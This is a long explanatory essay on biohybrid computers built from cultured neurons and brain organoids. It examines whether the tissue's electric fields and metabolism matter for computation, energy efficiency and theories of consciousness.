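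The slowing is stronger evidence, but something other than the field could cause it. Active axons release potassium, which can build up in a confined space and change how action potentials travel. Striebel and colleagues consider this unlikely because four axons, each one micrometre wide, fill only about 2 per cent of the channel, so the ions can diffuse away.

The same figure is a problem for their own explanation. A channel 30 micrometres wide and 5 high has about 190 times the cross-section of one such axon. If the fluid inside and outside the axon conducts equally well, only about 1/190 of the action potential's voltage is lost outside, or about half a millivolt out of 100. In the simplest theory of conduction, speed is inversely proportional to the square root of the total resistance along the current's path, so four axons firing together would slow down by only about 1 per cent.

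Such a small change would be hard to detect. In *A multielectrode array microchannel platform reveals both transient and slow changes*, Habibey, Latifi and colleagues (2017) measured an average action potential speed of 0.46 metres per second in young cultures in similar channels, with a standard deviation of 0.12. The slowing in the printed circuits was probably much greater than 1 per cent, so either the axons had much less fluid around them than this calculation assumes, or something other than the field slowed the signals. Less fluid would also have let potassium build up more easily.

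Habibey and colleagues' study, which used rat neurons, suggests two other explanations. Action potentials travelled more slowly in the half of the channel further from the cell bodies, and the bundled stretch in the printed circuits was also further from the cell bodies. They also travelled faster in older cultures, so action potentials in the printed circuits might have sped up over the weeks even if no neurons had died. Neither explanation easily accounts for the printed circuit that slowed down and then sped up. That circuit is therefore the best evidence for ephaptic coupling in the printed circuits, but it is only one circuit, with ten action potentials measured at each stage.

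Striebel and colleagues cite the rat study as evidence that adding axons to a channel does not slow conduction by making ions build up. But if adding axons did not slow conduction at all in that study, the result is also evidence against the field slowing it. The printed circuits make it plausible that human neurons in a dish affect one another through their fields when their axons run close together, but they do not establish it, because the researchers neither measured nor altered the field.

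### Confined axons and ordinary cultures

A narrow channel strengthens any ephaptic effect because current cannot spread into the surrounding fluid. According to *Recording Large Extracellular Spikes in Microchannels along Many Axonal Sites*, silicone channels amplify the signals of axons by a factor of 20 to 150. Habibey and colleagues compared their channels with the larger chambers that held the cell bodies, and with cultures that had no silicone structure.

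| Location | Largest signal (microvolts) | Weakest effective pulse (millivolts) |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow channels | 1,000 | 250 |
| Chambers with cell bodies | 400 | 500 |
| Unconfined cultures | Not given | 800 |

Confinement made the neurons' signals larger and the neurons easier to stimulate. In an ordinary culture, axons cross one another in many directions under an open layer of fluid, so they should affect one another much less than axons in a channel. An organoid is probably somewhere in between, because its cells are packed closely with little fluid between them, but most of its axons do not run in parallel bundles.

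### An estimate of the field

None of the three organoid studies gives the strength of the field, so the following estimate is only illustrative. Yokoi and colleagues counted an electrode as part of a spreading wave if its signal reached at least 30 microvolts. Suppose that the potential differs by 30 to 100 microvolts between two points half a millimetre apart. The average field between them is then

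30 µV / 0.5 mm = 0.06 V/m

at the lower end and

100 µV / 0.5 mm = 0.2 V/m

at the upper end.

The true value could be lower, because the difference between two potentials that rise and fall together is smaller than either signal. It could also be higher close to a group of active cells. A measured gradient would be better, but the closest available figure is for brain slices. Rebollo and colleagues recorded potentials across a cut, 1.5 to 3 millimetres from the source, that correspond to only about 0.002 volts per metre.

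The estimated field is about an eighth to two fifths of the 0.5 volts per metre that changed the rhythm of ferret brain slices. Its upper end is above the minimum of about 0.1 volts per metre that Ruffini and colleagues consider sufficient to affect neural circuits. Fields in living brains are stronger, at about 1 to 10 volts per metre according to measurements cited in *Weak Sinusoidal Electric Fields Entrain Spontaneous Ca Transients in the Dendritic Tufts*.

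Goldwyn and Rinzel (2015), in *Neuronal coupling by endogenous electric fields*, modelled a part of the auditory brainstem where sounds produce potentials of about a millivolt outside the cells, at least ten times the difference assumed here. Even there, they describe the field's effects on neurons as "small but not negligible".

With a polarisation length of 0.2 millimetres, the estimated field would change a neuron's membrane voltage by 0.012 to 0.04 millivolts. A neuron whose voltage is already climbing towards threshold at 0.1 millivolts per millisecond would then fire about 0.1 to 0.4 milliseconds earlier. DishBrain counted spikes in 10-millisecond windows, so a shift of 0.4 milliseconds would move only about 4 per cent of spikes into a different window. This would hardly affect the paddle unless the network amplified it.

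### Why flat cultures probably have weaker fields

The estimate is for an organoid, but DishBrain and the CL1 use flat cultures, whose cells point in random directions. If 800,000 identical cells pointing in random directions were active together, their combined dipole would typically be about 900 times weaker than if they all pointed the same way. A flat culture also lacks the layers that separate current sinks from sources in a cortex.

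Random orientation also weakens the response to a field. A field across the culture would push some neurons towards firing and others away from it, so it might barely change the total number of spikes. In the brain slices with one half upside down, for example, the voltage crossed the cut but the rhythm on the other side did not follow. Organoids have somewhat more structure. Sharf and colleagues saw nerve fibres that appeared to line up in some regions, but did not test whether this strengthened the field.

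The fluid above a culture weakens the field further. Shifman and Lewis (2018), in *A generalized platform for modeling electric field effects on neuronal dynamics*, suggest that ephaptic coupling may matter in brain regions of lower conductivity, but the salt solution over a culture has a conductivity of about 1.5 siemens per metre at body temperature, roughly five times that of grey matter. The same current therefore produces about a fifth of the potential it would in grey matter. The chip's insulating surface partly makes up for this by keeping current from spreading downwards, which can at most double the potential.

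A flat culture therefore has many small fields close to its cells, but there is little reason to expect a strong field organised across the whole dish. Neighbouring cells might still affect one another through these small fields, since the potential can change steeply over a few micrometres. Nobody has shown that this happens in the cultures that play Pong or run in the CL1.

### What reaches the software

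Most biohybrid computers use only spikes as their output. According to the preprint of the cart-pole study, Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues chose two neurons in each organoid to receive information about the pole's angle and two others to control the cart. The firing rates of the second pair determined how hard the software pushed the cart. The slow waves played no direct part in controlling it.

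A machine that ignores the slow signal still has the field in its tissue. If the field made a neuron fire earlier, the recorded spike would be earlier too, and the software could respond to the difference. A designer could also give the readout the slow signal along with the spikes. Higher accuracy would then show that the slow signal contains useful information, but not that the field affects the cells, because a readout could use a potential that had no influence on any neuron.

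Stimulation adds a much stronger field. If an electrode on an insulating chip delivers 15 microamperes, as in the printed circuits, into open fluid with a conductivity of 1.5 siemens per metre, the field 100 micrometres away is about 160 volts per metre, 800 times the upper estimate for an organoid's own field. Each pulse lasts only a fraction of a millisecond, so the tissue's field is undisturbed most of the time, but the pulses may still alter the tissue's later activity. The review *Neuron matters* notes that an applied field could interfere with ephaptic effects, and that these effects could change how well stimulation works.

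The machine's electronics, such as the separate readout layer that *Engineering brain organoids for functional validation and translational applications* describes in Brainoware, are outside the tissue's field. In a system of linked units such as HIVE, one culture's field also has no meaningful effect on cultures in other units. Even if an organised field helped one piece of tissue process information, no single field would extend over the whole computer.

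### The missing experiment

To find out whether the field helps a biohybrid computer, researchers would have to disturb the field while leaving the synapses working, then measure the effect on performance. No published study of a culture or organoid appears to have done this.

In the cart-pole study, drugs that block excitatory synapses abolished the organoids' learning, according to a figure reproduced in AZoLifeSciences' *Lab-Grown Brain Tissue Masters a Classic Computing Benchmark* (2026). The learning therefore depended on synapses, but the drugs would also have weakened the field, so the test cannot show whether the field contributed. Striebel and colleagues varied the number of axons running together but gave their circuits no task.

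Research on animals has the opposite problem, because it includes a task but does not change the field. MIT News describes one such analysis, which, like Pinotsis and Miller's, used Granger causality and a field calculated from recordings. *Biotechnical Multiscale Engineering of Scaffolds for Stem Cell and Organoid Research* proposes using feedback electric fields for communication and computation in organoids, but says that experimental prototypes are still needed.

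The missing experiment could adapt the feedback circuit that Fröhlich and McCormick used on brain slices. Researchers would first train the tissue on a task such as cart-pole, then freeze the encoder and decoder. While the tissue performed the task, electronics would measure its slow potential and apply an opposing field. If the tissue's own field helped, the score should fall.

A fall in the score when the tissue's field is cancelled would not be enough to show that the machine uses that field, because any applied field might disturb the cells. The researchers would also need to replay the same applied field at the wrong times. If the tissue's field mattered, cancelling it should lower the score more than the replay does. Test pulses before and during the experiment could help check that the synapses still worked normally.

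This method would suit organoids with aligned cells better than flat cultures, because two plates can apply a smooth field across a dish but cannot cancel a field that changes direction from one cell to the next. Striebel and colleagues suggest shielding axons from one another's fields by adding cells that wrap the axons in myelin. But myelin also speeds up action potentials, so any change in performance could come from the faster signals rather than the shielding.

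A different experiment would test whether a field can carry information that a task needs. Researchers could place two pieces of tissue a fraction of a millimetre apart, since Hunt and MacIver report that slow waves have crossed gaps of up to 400 micrometres, and put a thin barrier between them to block chemicals. They would send inputs to one piece and read the answers from the other. The inputs would have to be flashes of light that affect only the first piece, because electrical input pulses could cross the gap directly. They would also have to count only spikes from neurons in the second piece, because an electrode there could pick up the first piece's voltage. If the answers were still better than chance, the field would have carried information between the pieces. That would show that a field can contribute to a computation, although an intact culture with working synapses might not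 rely on it.

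## What the living cells' metabolism adds

Neural tissue also differs from a chip in having a metabolism, the chemical activity by which a cell takes in energy and matter and maintains itself. Without oxygen and glucose, a neuron can no longer run the pumps that maintain its ion gradients, and it soon dies, whereas a transistor that loses power stops working but is unharmed.

*The Energy Homeostasis Principle*, a paper on how neurons regulate their energy use, cites an estimate that signalling uses nearly 75 per cent of grey matter's energy. Most of this energy is used to restore the ion gradients that signals run down. A neuron also uses energy to make proteins and lipids and to move material along its axon. Each living cell in a biohybrid computer maintains itself in the sense that it repairs its own membrane and builds its own ion channels.

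The culture as a whole does much less to maintain itself. It cannot find food, dispose of its waste or keep itself warm, so machines do these jobs. In an animal, the heart supplies the brain with blood and the brainstem helps to control the heart, so each depends on the other. The pumps in a biohybrid computer keep the cells alive but would keep running if the cells died.

### Life support

A life-support system has to feed the cells, remove their waste, and keep the acidity and salt concentration of the surrounding fluid stable. In *Harnessing Intelligence from Brain Cells In Vitro*, Kagan, Habibollahi and colleagues (2025) recommend a slow, continuous flow of this nutrient fluid, called culture medium. The simplest systems discard used medium. Others recirculate it a limited number of times, and more elaborate ones also filter it.

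*Open and remotely accessible Neuroplatform for research in wetware computing* (Jordan, Kutter and colleagues, 2024) describes FinalSpark's system, in which each organoid sits on a permeable membrane above a chamber that holds 170 microlitres of medium. Only a thin film of fluid separates the top of the organoid from the humid air of the incubator. A pump moves 15 microlitres of medium a minute, enough to replace the chamber's contents about every 11 minutes. A second system swaps old medium for fresh every 24 or 48 hours (the paper gives both figures). Sensors measure temperature, humidity, oxygen and carbon dioxide, and a camera under each chip helps detect dying tissue, bubbles and changes in the colour of a dye that indicates acidity.

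Even with this flow, oxygen can reach the middle of an organoid only by diffusing past cells that consume it. If a spherical organoid of radius *R* consumes oxygen at a constant rate *q* per unit of volume, the concentration at its centre is

*C*₀ − *qR*² / (6*D*),

where *C*₀ is the concentration at the surface and *D* measures how easily oxygen diffuses through the tissue. The centre runs out of oxygen when *R* reaches √(6*DC*₀/*q*). A more detailed model, which Vijakumaran, Anjum and colleagues (2026) cite in *Air–liquid interface–centered oxygen engineering in human brain organoids*, puts the limit for a uniform ball of neurons at a diameter of about 1.4 millimetres. By the simple formula, doubling the cells' oxygen consumption would reduce this to about 1 millimetre, so harder-working tissue has to be thinner.

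Many organoids grow to 3 or 4 millimetres. Vijakumaran and colleagues explain that the most active neurons tend to lie near the surface, while the interior contains less active cells or fluid-filled cavities. By day 60, more than half of the cells between 150 and 600 micrometres from the surface may be short of oxygen or dead. Lactic acid and carbon dioxide also build up inside. Shaking the dish improves the oxygen supply only at the surface, so some laboratories cut organoids into slices 200 to 500 micrometres thick and grow them where the culture medium meets the air. FinalSpark avoids most of the problem by using organoids about half a millimetre across.

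### Working lifetimes

Jordan and colleagues report that their organoids at first survived for only a few hours on the electrodes. Improvements, mainly to the flow of medium, extended this to as much as 100 days "in best cases". The average was probably much shorter, because the team replaced the organoids on a chip more than 250 times over four years. Even if all four of the platform's chips were in constant use, each set of organoids stayed in place for an average of at most 23 days, though some replacements may have been for new experiments rather than because the tissue had died. The current needed to make the neurons fire rose as the organoids aged, possibly because glia grew around the electrodes.

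The six months that Cortical Labs gives for the CL1 is a maximum, not an average. Both companies' cells also need long preparation. FinalSpark's organoids are ready for the electrodes at about 12 weeks, and the neurons that Zhou and colleagues used in the CL1 took about 90 days to mature.

Organoids can survive far longer when they aren't connected to a computer. Irene Faravelli, Noelia Antón-Bolaños and colleagues in Paola Arlotta's laboratory at Harvard kept organoids of the human cortex alive for more than five years (*Human brain organoids record the passage of time over multiple years*, Nature, August 2026), or nearly six according to NIH's *Brain organoid maturation is driven by a lifelike developmental clock* (2026). Harvard describes this as three times the previous record. The cells' gene activity changed on roughly the same schedule as in a human brain, as did the chemical marks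 on their DNA that researchers use to estimate biological age. Some of these changes normally happen after birth.

The cells also seemed to retain a record of their age, which set the timing of their development. When the researchers combined precursor cells from nine-month-old organoids with cells from 15-day-old ones, the older cells skipped early steps of development. Within two weeks they produced cell types that normally appear at about two months, according to The Transmitter's *Five-year-old human brain organoids aged on schedule*.

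Although the organoids survived for five years, they began to lose neuronal signals after about a year. The team then grew a new set in a version of BrainPhys, a commercial medium, with less glucose and a more natural balance of ions than the usual medium. At one year these organoids had more neurons and stronger electrical activity than those in the usual medium, and they still fired in bursts at two years. *Glucose concentration of neuronal media formulations influences PINK1-dependent mitophagy in human iNeurons* found that human neurons in BrainPhys fired more and used more oxygen. A medium that keeps neurons active may therefore worsen the shortage of oxygen in a large organoid. The Harvard organoids still lack a full blood supply and the complete layers of a cortex, according to UMC Utrecht.

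### How much energy the cells and the machine use

Companies often justify living computers by the brain's efficiency, but none of the figures below was measured on a biohybrid computer. FinalSpark (2023) points out that a human brain runs on 20 watts, and cites an estimate that silicon would need 10 megawatts to match it. Scientific American's *These Living Computers Are Made from Human Neurons* quotes the company's co-founder Fred Jordan, whose goal is artificial intelligence for "100,000 times less energy". *Brain Organoid Computing* (2025) compares the brain with a supercomputer that draws 24.6 megawatts and concludes that the brain is a thousand to a million times more efficient.

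The power of the cells in a CL1 can be estimated from the energy use of neurons in a brain. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, calculated that a million neurons of the cerebral cortex, with their supporting glia, use about 0.016 kilocalories a day. Converted to watts, this is

0.016 × 4,184 J / 86,400 s ≈ 0.00077 W,

or 0.77 milliwatts. Cultured neurons may use less if they are less active. Cortical Labs puts the whole machine at about 25 watts, according to The Next Web's *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating*. The number of neurons is uncertain, so the table uses the three figures in circulation.

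| Neurons in the CL1 | Power of the cells (milliwatts) | Power of the machine ÷ power of the cells |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.155 | 160,000 |
| 800,000 | 0.62 | 40,000 |
| 8 million | 6.2 | 4,000 |

A CL1 with 800,000 neurons would use about 110 kilowatt-hours in six months. The cells would account for less than 3 watt-hours of that, and the rest runs the pumps, heating, gas control and electronics.

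The company's own power figures vary. Information Age's *This Melbourne data centre runs on human brain cells* gives 30 watts for each unit. For a rack of 20, DataCentreNews UK reports about 600 watts and The Next Web 800 to 1,000. The larger rack figure may include shared equipment. The Next Web also corrected a widely repeated report that attributed the rack's draw of 850 to 1,000 watts to a single unit.

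A human body also spends energy on keeping its brain alive, but proportionately far less. The brain accounts for about 20 per cent of the body's energy use, so the whole body uses about five times as much energy as the brain, whereas the CL1 with 800,000 neurons uses 40,000 times as much as its neurons. The gap would narrow if the same machine could support more cells. But to reach the body's ratio at 25 watts, the CL1 would have to hold more than six billion cortical neurons, and that much tissue would need something like a blood supply.

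### Energy for each useful operation

Neurons do seem efficient when considered alone. *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* cites an estimate for rodents of about 2.2 billion ATP molecules per neuron per second, excluding housekeeping. At four spikes a second and about 50 kilojoules per mole of ATP, this is roughly 46 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per spike. If each spike reaches a thousand synapses, the neuron uses about 0.05 picojoules per synapse. Neuromorphic chips, which imitate the spiking of neurons in silicon, use 10 to 24 picojoules per synaptic event, according to figures collected by Anzà, Anzà and Magliaro in *Life-cycle assessment of biohybrid neural computing systems*. On these assumptions the neuron is 200 to 500 times more efficient. The advantage may be larger, since *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* reports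 that action potentials use less energy than the standard estimates predict.

A synaptic event is useful only if the task needs it. In the CL1 experiment that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, each image had 16 pixels, so a simple linear classifier would need 16 multiplications. At 23.6 picojoules each, these would use about 0.4 nanojoules (billionths of a joule). If a CL1 with 800,000 neurons gave one answer a second, the machine would use 25 joules per answer, more than 60 billion times as much. The cells alone would use 0.62 millijoules, over a million times as much as the multiplications, because all of them have to stay alive even though the problem needs very few of them.

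This comparison somewhat favours the chip, because the figure for each operation leaves out the power that the rest of a silicon computer uses. It also may not hold for harder tasks, in which more of the neurons' activity might be useful, but no harder task yet exists on which to make the comparison. NUS Medicine (2026), which hosts the 20-unit rack in Singapore, says that biological computing could use "only a fraction of the power required by digital computers". The Next Web notes that the partners gave no benchmark or figure for work done per watt.

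Anzà and colleagues know of no peer-reviewed assessment of the environmental impact of a complete biohybrid computer. They cite an estimate, extrapolated from data on cultivated meat, that an organoid with its life support uses about 75 watts per kilogram, compared with 14 for brain tissue. Electrodes and recording equipment raise the figure to about a million watts per kilogram. Anzà and colleagues also point out that a processor can power down between tasks, while life support runs continuously, so the energy used per answer depends on how many answers the tissue produces before it dies. A full account would include the energy used during the months of growth before the tissue's first task. Current machines draw little power, but there is no evidence that they do any task with less energy than a chip designed for it.

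### Thompson on life and mind

Metabolism might also matter because, according to several philosophers and scientists, it is part of what makes a mind possible, whether or not it makes a good computer. The philosopher Evan Thompson defends a version of this idea in *Mind in Life* (2007), arguing that life and mind share a basic organisation and that minds are an enriched form of the self-organisation found in all living things.

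Thompson starts from autopoiesis, or self-production, a concept from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. A bacterium is the standard example. Chemical reactions inside it produce its membrane, and the membrane keeps the reactions together. The bacterium has to keep producing itself to continue existing, so some things are good or bad for it. Sugar, for example, is food only because organisms need it. A bacterium that swims towards sugar is responding to what the sugar means for its survival, and Thompson calls this sense-making. He regards it as the simplest form of cognition, but does not conclude in the book that bacteria are conscious.

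A functionalist can object that self-production explains where an organism's needs came from but is not required for a mind. Patients on dialysis or a ventilator rely on machines for functions their bodies once performed, and they still have minds. If a machine can replace a kidney, machines could in principle take over the rest of the body's maintenance.

*Embodiment or Envatment?* (2010), by Diego Cosmelli and Thompson, offers the basis for a reply. It examines the thought experiment of a brain kept alive in a vat. They argue that besides supplying blood and signals, the vat would have to respond continually to the brain's activity, as a body does, which would make it a substitute body. On this account, a patient who depends on a machine can still have a mind because the patient's brain helps to regulate a living body. The reply is persuasive about how real brains work, but it allows for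 an artificial body, so it doesn't show that every part of a system with a mind must be alive.

A neuron culture is a poor candidate for a self-maintaining system, even though its cells are alive. Each cell produces its own membrane, but the culture does not produce its own boundary or the conditions it needs. An organoid comes closer because it grows from stem cells and organises itself into a tissue with an inside and an outside, but it does not regulate its supply of food and oxygen either. Thompson's argument therefore applies more clearly to a single neuron than to the network that plays Pong.

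### Seth's biological naturalism

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth defends the view that only living systems can be conscious, though not necessarily all of them. He considers this plausible but does not claim to have proven it.

Seth's argument builds on predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts the causes of its sensory signals and corrects its predictions when they are wrong. Some of these signals come from inside the body, such as those about heartbeat, blood pressure and temperature. The brain's predictions about them serve mainly to keep the body within survivable limits. Seth proposes that emotions, and the basic feeling of being a living body, arise from this regulation. He adds that the need to stay alive extends down to the metabolism of individual cells, so a brain has no clear division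 between a program and the hardware that runs it.

The best-known functionalist objection comes from the philosopher David Chalmers. He imagines surgeons replacing a person's neurons one at a time with silicon parts that respond to every input exactly as the originals did. The person's behaviour stays the same throughout, including what they say about their experiences. If consciousness depended on living cells, it would fade or vanish without the person noticing, which Chalmers finds implausible.

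Seth replies that such perfect replacements may be impossible, because a neuron's behaviour depends on its biology. Research on energy use gives this reply some support. *The Energy Homeostasis Principle* proposes that neurons drive the activity of local networks by regulating their own energy, and *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* models how limits on energy can produce rhythms. A silicon part that ignored the cell's energy supply might therefore fire at the wrong times.

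But a functionalist could program the part to simulate the energy supply. If metabolism matters to the mind only through its effects on signals between cells, a part that calculates those effects should be enough. For Seth to be right, metabolism must matter in some further way. The thought experiment can't show whether it does, because the person would behave the same either way.

Biohybrid computers only partly fit Seth's view. The cells of a culture or an organoid are alive and regulate themselves, so they meet his most basic condition. But neither has a heart or a gut to regulate, and what happens in the task does not affect survival. When DishBrain missed the ball, its cells received random pulses but no less oxygen. Jordan and colleagues tried something closer to a bodily consequence. When an organoid reacted more strongly to stimulation, they used light to release dopamine, a chemical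 involved in the brain's response to reward. The organoid's response generally increased over five hours, but they note that one experiment cannot show that the dopamine caused this. Dopamine is also a signal and not a source of energy, so the organoid was still not working to keep itself alive.

Under Seth's argument, a culture and an organoid both qualify as candidates for consciousness if regulation within single cells is enough, but neither does if the argument requires a brain that regulates a body.

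### Godfrey-Smith on metabolism and brain dynamics

In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (2016), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith emphasises that a cell's chemistry takes place among molecules in water, at a scale where heat keeps everything in constant random motion. A cell biases this motion so that useful reactions happen more often, rather than pushing its parts around as a clock does. Godfrey-Smith argues that simple forms of sensing and acting grew out of this activity, and that later stages of animal evolution led to subjective experience.

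In *Metazoa* (2020), he also suggests that the brain's large-scale dynamic patterns may be part of the physical basis of experience. Besides the signals sent from cell to cell, these patterns include rhythms that spread across many cells and influence their activity. A conventional computer can represent such a rhythm as a series of numbers without its own circuits oscillating in the same way.

Functionalists reply that he has described the brain in too much detail. Any two people's brains differ in their exact chemistry and rhythms, yet both people are conscious, so some of these details must be irrelevant to consciousness. If a computer reproduces everything that affects thought and behaviour, they argue, it is arbitrary to require that it also reproduce how molecules move or the physical form of a rhythm.

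Godfrey-Smith can accept that many details are irrelevant and still deny that only the pattern of signals matters. Two human brains differ in detail but share the same kind of metabolism and large-scale activity, whereas a computer that simulates a brain has neither. His position also allows for artificial minds in principle, if engineers built hardware with the right physical dynamics. But the objection does show that his argument is incomplete, because he needs an independent reason to think that these features produce experience rather than merely accompany it in animals.

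On this view, the living cells in a culture or an organoid matter mainly for what they do together. Both have real metabolism and can fire in coordinated bursts. The organoid is the stronger candidate because it has slow waves, although their timing stays steady across the tissue only briefly. Neither has the integrated sensing and action of an animal, which is central to Godfrey-Smith's account of how experience evolved.

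The three views also differ about which change to these machines would matter most. FinalSpark's pumps already run under software control, so an engineer could make the flow of medium depend on an organoid's firing. The tissue would then have to regulate its activity to keep itself supplied, and this would bring it closer to what Thompson and Seth describe. Growing an organoid with richer and longer-lasting rhythms would probably matter more on Godfrey-Smith's view.

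## Whether only living tissue can supply the missing field

Seth and Thompson connect mind with life through metabolism and the regulation of a body, without relying on electric fields. A different argument starts from the field gap and reaches a similar conclusion. It has four premises:

1. The electric fields of neural tissue change what its neurons do.
2. A mind requires this change, or the field itself.
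3. Conventional chips lack it.
4. Nothing that isn't alive can supply it.

It would follow that only living tissue can supply the missing field. The second premise must be that a mind requires such a field, because if the field only helps a brain to think, other minds might work without it.

Experiments on brain slices support the first premise, at least for slow rhythms in aligned cells. Few people dispute the third for digital chips, whose designers suppress fields between components. The second and fourth are more contentious. Several theories of consciousness support a version of the second, but they either contradict the fourth or give no reason to believe it. Seth thinks only living systems can be conscious, but not because of their fields. None of these theorists defends all four premises, so the argument combines two separate views, that minds depend on fields and that minds must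 be alive.

### McFadden's conscious field

The biologist Johnjoe McFadden developed the conscious electromagnetic information (cemi) theory, which identifies consciousness with information in the brain's electromagnetic field. *Integrating information in the brain's EM field* (McFadden, 2020) starts from the binding problem, the question of how a person sees a single scene when different parts of the brain process colour, shape and motion.

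McFadden illustrates the problem with an AND gate, a circuit that outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. The output depends on both inputs but appears slightly later, when the inputs may already have changed. The gate therefore combines information over time, and no physical thing contains all of it at any single moment. He argues that chains of neurons have the same limitation. But the field at any point depends on all the surrounding charges at once. He concludes that only a field can physically unite information, and that consciousness is what this united information feels like from the inside.

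The fields of neurons that fire at different times largely cancel, so the theory predicts that consciousness accompanies synchronised firing. McFadden cites an experiment in which monkeys pulled a lever when what they saw changed. Their perception matched changes in the local field potential in two early visual areas, mainly at 9 to 30 cycles per second, but did not match the firing of neurons there. This is limited evidence for a conscious field, because the local field potential mainly reflects the inputs that neurons receive. The monkeys' perception may have depended on signals from other areas, with the potential as a by-product.

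McFadden thinks a field can be conscious only if it is complex enough to represent things and can influence behaviour, which rules out a toaster's field. The complexity condition explains why people lose consciousness in some epileptic seizures, when the field is strong but repetitive. However, Percy, Parra-Hinojosa and colleagues (2025) point out in *The “Actor Framework” for artificial consciousness* that the theory does not yet specify how to measure complexity. They put the field strength needed to influence behaviour at 2 to 4 volts per metre, but note that this threshold comes from human neurons. In another system, the equivalent test would be whether the field affects at least one working part.

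The claim that a field unites information at every point is doubtful. Percy and colleagues explain that six numbers fully describe the field at a point, three for the electric part and three for the magnetic part. Many different arrangements of active neurons could produce the same six numbers, and a cell at that point could not tell them apart. McFadden compares the field to a television signal that phones can pick up anywhere, but a phone recovers the programme by following the signal over time. McFadden's own objection to logic gates was that they combine information only over time.

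The brain's field is also quite local. McFadden estimates that one neuron's firing disturbs it over only about 80 micrometres, a region with at most 200 neurons. He proposes that chains of neurons firing in synchrony relay conscious information over longer distances. He argues that split-brain patients can seem to have two separate streams of consciousness because surgeons have broken this relay by cutting the bundle of axons between the two halves of the brain. But if axons have to carry the information across, they do much of the uniting that the theory attributes to the field.

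### Conscious patterns and resonance

The neurophysiologist Susan Pockett published a rival field theory at about the same time. According to McFadden's *Carving Nature at its Joints* (2023), the main difference is that Pockett's field is conscious but has no effect on neurons. Her theory therefore supports the second premise but contradicts the first.

Pockett holds that a field is conscious if it has the right shape. Percy and colleagues describe this shape as a three-dimensional pattern of charge in the cortex, in the order negative, positive, neutral, positive. In this theory, visual signals that have only reached layer 4 of the cortex are unconscious until feedback reaches layer 1 and produces strong local field potentials. If the pattern is all that matters, any device that produced it would be conscious, even one without cells.

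Tam Hunt and the psychologist Jonathan Schooler hold that all matter has at least a trace of consciousness, mainly in its electromagnetic fields. In their general resonance theory, fields that oscillate together exchange information faster and can combine into a more complex consciousness. The slowest rhythm that the parts share determines how far this consciousness extends. Smaller conscious entities remain within the larger one.

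Hunt and Jones state that the theory applies to any structure made of ordinary matter, biological or not, which contradicts the fourth premise. Their claim also makes the difference between brains and chips a matter of degree. The transistors in a processor switch in time with a shared clock signal, so Hunt and Schooler would need to explain why this isn't the kind of resonance that creates a complex mind.

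### How developed the field theories are

In August 2025 Percy and colleagues searched for theories that place consciousness in a physical field, and found 21 that met their criteria. They scored how fully each theory answers seven questions, such as what experience minimally requires, where one conscious being ends and another begins, and what determines the content of an experience. A score of 3 means the theory describes a specific mechanism with some measurable features, and a 5 means experiments have validated it.

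Sixteen theories scored at least 3 on one or more questions, but none scored 5 on any. Only Pockett's account of how information becomes conscious scored 4. Five theories, including McFadden's and Pockett's, scored at least 3 on three questions, and none did so on more. Hunt and Schooler's did so on one. No theory scored above 2 on the content of experience, which includes whether the experience feels good or bad. Someone who accepted one of these theories would therefore still have little idea what a given field feels, if anything.

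The scores measure detail, not credibility. Percy and colleagues also find that the three theories they studied most closely, including McFadden's, rule out complex consciousness in digital computers. That result is partly due to their selection, which included only theories that treat fields as basic physical things and not just a convenient way to describe particles.

### Whether the field is strong enough

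In *Computing with electromagnetic fields rather than binary digits*, McFadden (2025) accepts that the brain's fields are weak and would usually be unable to affect whether neurons fire. He argues that they can still affect neurons already close to their firing threshold, and that conscious processing may be only a "trickle" compared with the brain's unconscious activity.

In a neuron already close to threshold, as in the earlier examples, a field of 2 to 4 volts per metre would make the next spike come about 4 to 8 milliseconds earlier. But the effect depends on frequency. The rhythms that Percy and colleagues list for visual areas in McFadden's theory range from 9 to 50 cycles per second. At 30 cycles per second, Anastassiou and colleagues needed a field above the brain's usual range to shift the timing of spikes. Weaker fields shifted it only at much slower rhythms, which are typical of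 deep sleep. This doesn't refute the theory, because networks can amplify small effects, but the evidence for the field's influence is weakest at the frequencies most important to the theory.

McFadden also cites magnetic stimulation through the skull. This typically produces fields of around 100 volts per metre, at least twenty times the brain's usual maximum, though he describes them as about as strong as the brain's own. Its effects on perception are therefore weak evidence of what the brain's own field does.

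In Scientific American's *Consciousness Might Hide in Our Brain’s Electric Fields*, Hunt reports that field effects spread through grey matter about 5,000 times faster than neural firing, cubes this number, and concludes that fields could hold up to 125 billion times as much information. He warns that the brain may not realise this potential, but the calculation itself is unsound. The amount of information a signal carries depends on how quickly the sender can change it and how finely the receiver can distinguish the changes, not on how fast it travels. At the speed given in *The goo that binds us*, 47 to 57 kilometres per second, a field would cross a 15-centimetre brain in about 3 microseconds, roughly 1/300 of the duration of a single action potential.

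Even a strong influence on firing would be little evidence that the field is conscious. Warming a neuron by a few degrees also changes how it fires, and nobody concludes from this that consciousness is heat. Field theorists need a separate reason to single out the field, such as McFadden's claim that nothing else can unite information.

### Three ways to understand the gap

The way to close the field gap depends on what chips lack. They may lack a causal influence, in which the field that a system's parts produce together changes what those parts do. They may lack a computation, if the field makes neurons respond to their inputs in ways that a program without it would get wrong. Or they may lack a certain kind of physical field, whether or not it affects anything.

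The table gives the answer for three proposed substitutes.

| What chips lack | Software that simulates the field | Chip whose parts interact through fields | Device that produces neuron-like fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| A causal influence | No | Yes | Yes, if the field affects the device's parts |
| A computation | Yes, if accurate enough | Yes, if it has the same effect on the output | Yes, if it has the same effect on the output |
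| A physical field | No | Only if the field has the required properties | Yes, if it copies the required properties |

Programs that simulate the field's effects already exist. Shifman and Lewis (2019), in *ELFENN*, introduced a program that models ephaptic coupling between spiking neurons. A simpler model, in *Can ephapticity contribute to brain complexity?*, adds the effect as a single term:

d*V*/d*t* = *aV*² + *bV* − *cI*ₑ + *I*₀.

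Here *V* is the membrane voltage, *a* and *b* describe the membrane, *I*₀ is the neuron's other input, *I*ₑ is the input from the field, and *c* is the strength of the field's effect. Setting *c* to zero removes this effect. An ordinary computer can calculate the field term as easily as the others.

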